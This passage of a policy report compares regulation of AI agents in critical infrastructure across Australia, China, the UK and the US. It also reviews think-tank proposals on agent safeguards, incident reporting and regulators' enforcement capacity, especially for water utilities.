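Australia relies mainly on its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. Operators of many critical assets must keep a written programme for managing serious risks, including cyber and supply-chain risks. This requirement would cover an AI agent, although it does not mention agents. Operators must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly disrupts an essential service, and within 72 hours if its effects are less severe. The Department of Home Affairs enforces the Act and can order an operator to correct a seriously deficient programme. A water utility generally comes under the Act only if it serves at least 100,000 connections.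 In December 2025 the government chose to rely on existing laws instead of introducing mandatory safeguards for AI.

China's rules set the shortest deadline for reporting incidents. Under measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report larger ones within an hour. Sector regulators decide which organisations count as critical and notify them, while the cyberspace administration coordinates and the police supervise security. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, raises fines to as much as 10 million yuan when a failure to meet security duties causes critical infrastructure to lose its main functions. It also calls for risk monitoring and safety supervision of AI. The law's operator duties cover an agent as part of the network it runs on. Outsiders have little information about how consistently the authorities enforce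 these duties.

The size thresholds in the UK and Australia exclude many of the small operators with the fewest security staff. American rules cover smaller operators, including water systems serving just over 3,300 people, which must complete risk assessments, but the rules require much less.

### Proposals for stronger rules

Three American think tanks suggested to CAISI how the government could go further. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) proposed the most demanding plan. Its paper *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asks NIST to set minimum engineering requirements for what an agent may do, how it uses tools, and how operators control changes to it and limit damage. Federal purchasing rules would then make these requirements mandatory.

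FDD proposes that engineers start with the worst outcome an agent could cause and design the system so that the agent cannot produce it, using a method from Idaho National Laboratory. Agencies would test agents before use and after major updates, and suppliers would list each system's components, including the origins of its model and data. These rules would bind only companies that sell to the government, but a supplier might build one product for all its customers, so a water utility could benefit even without a law covering water utilities.

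The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) proposes tiered access in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), with the strongest hacking capabilities reserved for users who are traceable and have suitable expertise and internal controls. AI companies already run such schemes, but each has its own opaque criteria, and approval from one doesn't carry over to another. A common credential would help a security firm that protects several utilities, but it would do little against attackers who use open models or illegally resold accounts, and a small utility might struggle to qualify.

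FAI also wants a common format for reporting incidents while agents are in use, including near misses such as an attack that a safeguard blocked. These reports could fill a serious gap in the evidence. If utilities reported only successful attacks, and there was one in a year, nobody could tell from the reports whether safeguards had stopped 999 others or none.

Hayum and colleagues, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), emphasise shared standards more. They recommend open standards for verifying an agent's identity, agreed definitions of abnormal behaviour, and standard incident reports that could extend to cloud providers and online services. They also suggest voluntary guidelines for companies to keep records of agents' behaviour, though not necessarily the content of their work, for a minimum period such as 30 days. Many business customers, however, prefer suppliers that keep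 no records. Thirty days may also be too short, because a false statement planted in an agent's memory can resurface after the record of its arrival has been deleted.

FDD wants mandatory reporting too, but it would start by having existing information-sharing centres add categories for agent incidents. These centres depend on their members' cooperation and can't fine a utility that fails to report an incident. CIRCIA would provide a stronger legal basis if its final rule clearly covered agents' mistakes.

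### The case for staying voluntary

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that nobody yet knows which detailed requirements would work. Published defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them, and no official guide sets a pass mark for testing agents. If a regulator required a particular filter today, utilities might have to keep paying for it after attackers had learned to get past it. The slow pace of the grid standards makes that risk worse.

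Compliance can also distract from security. According to RTO Insider, speakers at a workshop run by the Texas grid's reliability body warned that meeting the CIP standards is not enough to keep a system secure. NERC itself cautions against adding requirements indiscriminately. If a utility has two IT staff, new paperwork takes time away from their other work, perhaps installing patches.

A 2015 law may encourage organisations to share information about cyber threats by protecting them from some liability, but it does not require them to report incidents (JD Supra, *On the Sixth Day of Data*). The law lapsed in October 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. Leading associations of infrastructure operators want it renewed for another ten years and say AI makes this urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Hayum and colleagues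 want any renewal to explicitly cover records of agents' behaviour.

These arguments are much stronger against detailed design rules than against a duty to report. A reporting rule doesn't require regulators to know which safeguard works, and the reports would help them find out. Voluntary reporting also gives a misleading picture if the operators with the worst security are the least likely to take part. Mandatory reporting is still a burden, since a utility may have to write its report while it is trying to restore water service. Mascellino notes that many commenters on the proposed CIRCIA rule asked for a narrower scope and less work.

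The choice is harder for limits on what an agent may control, because much of the harm from a dosing error would fall on a water company's customers. But making a rule binding doesn't guarantee compliance, as the record of federal agencies shows.

### Who has the capacity to enforce?

Among US agencies, CISA would take on the most new work. The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. If 5% of them reported one incident a year, CISA would receive about 15,800 reports a year, or 43 a day. At two hours each, reading them would occupy about 18 full-time staff, which is manageable. Warning other operators in time and finding organisations that failed to report would take far more work. CISA can demand information from an organisation, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to go to court only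 if it has reason to suspect that the organisation is hiding an incident.

CISA is trying to rebuild after losing about a third of its staff in 2025. In September 2026 it was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies while it finished the reporting rule (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Its acting director, Nick Andersen, wanted generalists who could "pivot from day to day" (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Generalists make sense for an agency that has to cover sixteen sectors with limited resources, but judging whether an agent can safely adjust a chlorine dose takes someone who understands water treatment as well as AI.

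CISA's political position is also uncertain. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was missing from the project, although its job includes helping those infrastructure organisations. The agency still co-wrote that month's incident practices, so the White House has not shut it out of AI security altogether. However, a utility with a question about its agent now has at least two federal bodies to ask, and neither has general authority to order changes.

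Specialist regulators may be better placed to enforce limits on agents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licenses reactors, and NERC's regional bodies audit grid companies. State utility commissions can question a company's spending and safety together, and New York's commission can start with the AI uses listed under the state's order. The water sector has no comparable national regulator for security. Unless Congress gives the EPA or another body clear authority, the utility and its state will mostly decide whether to connect an agent to a town's treatment plant.
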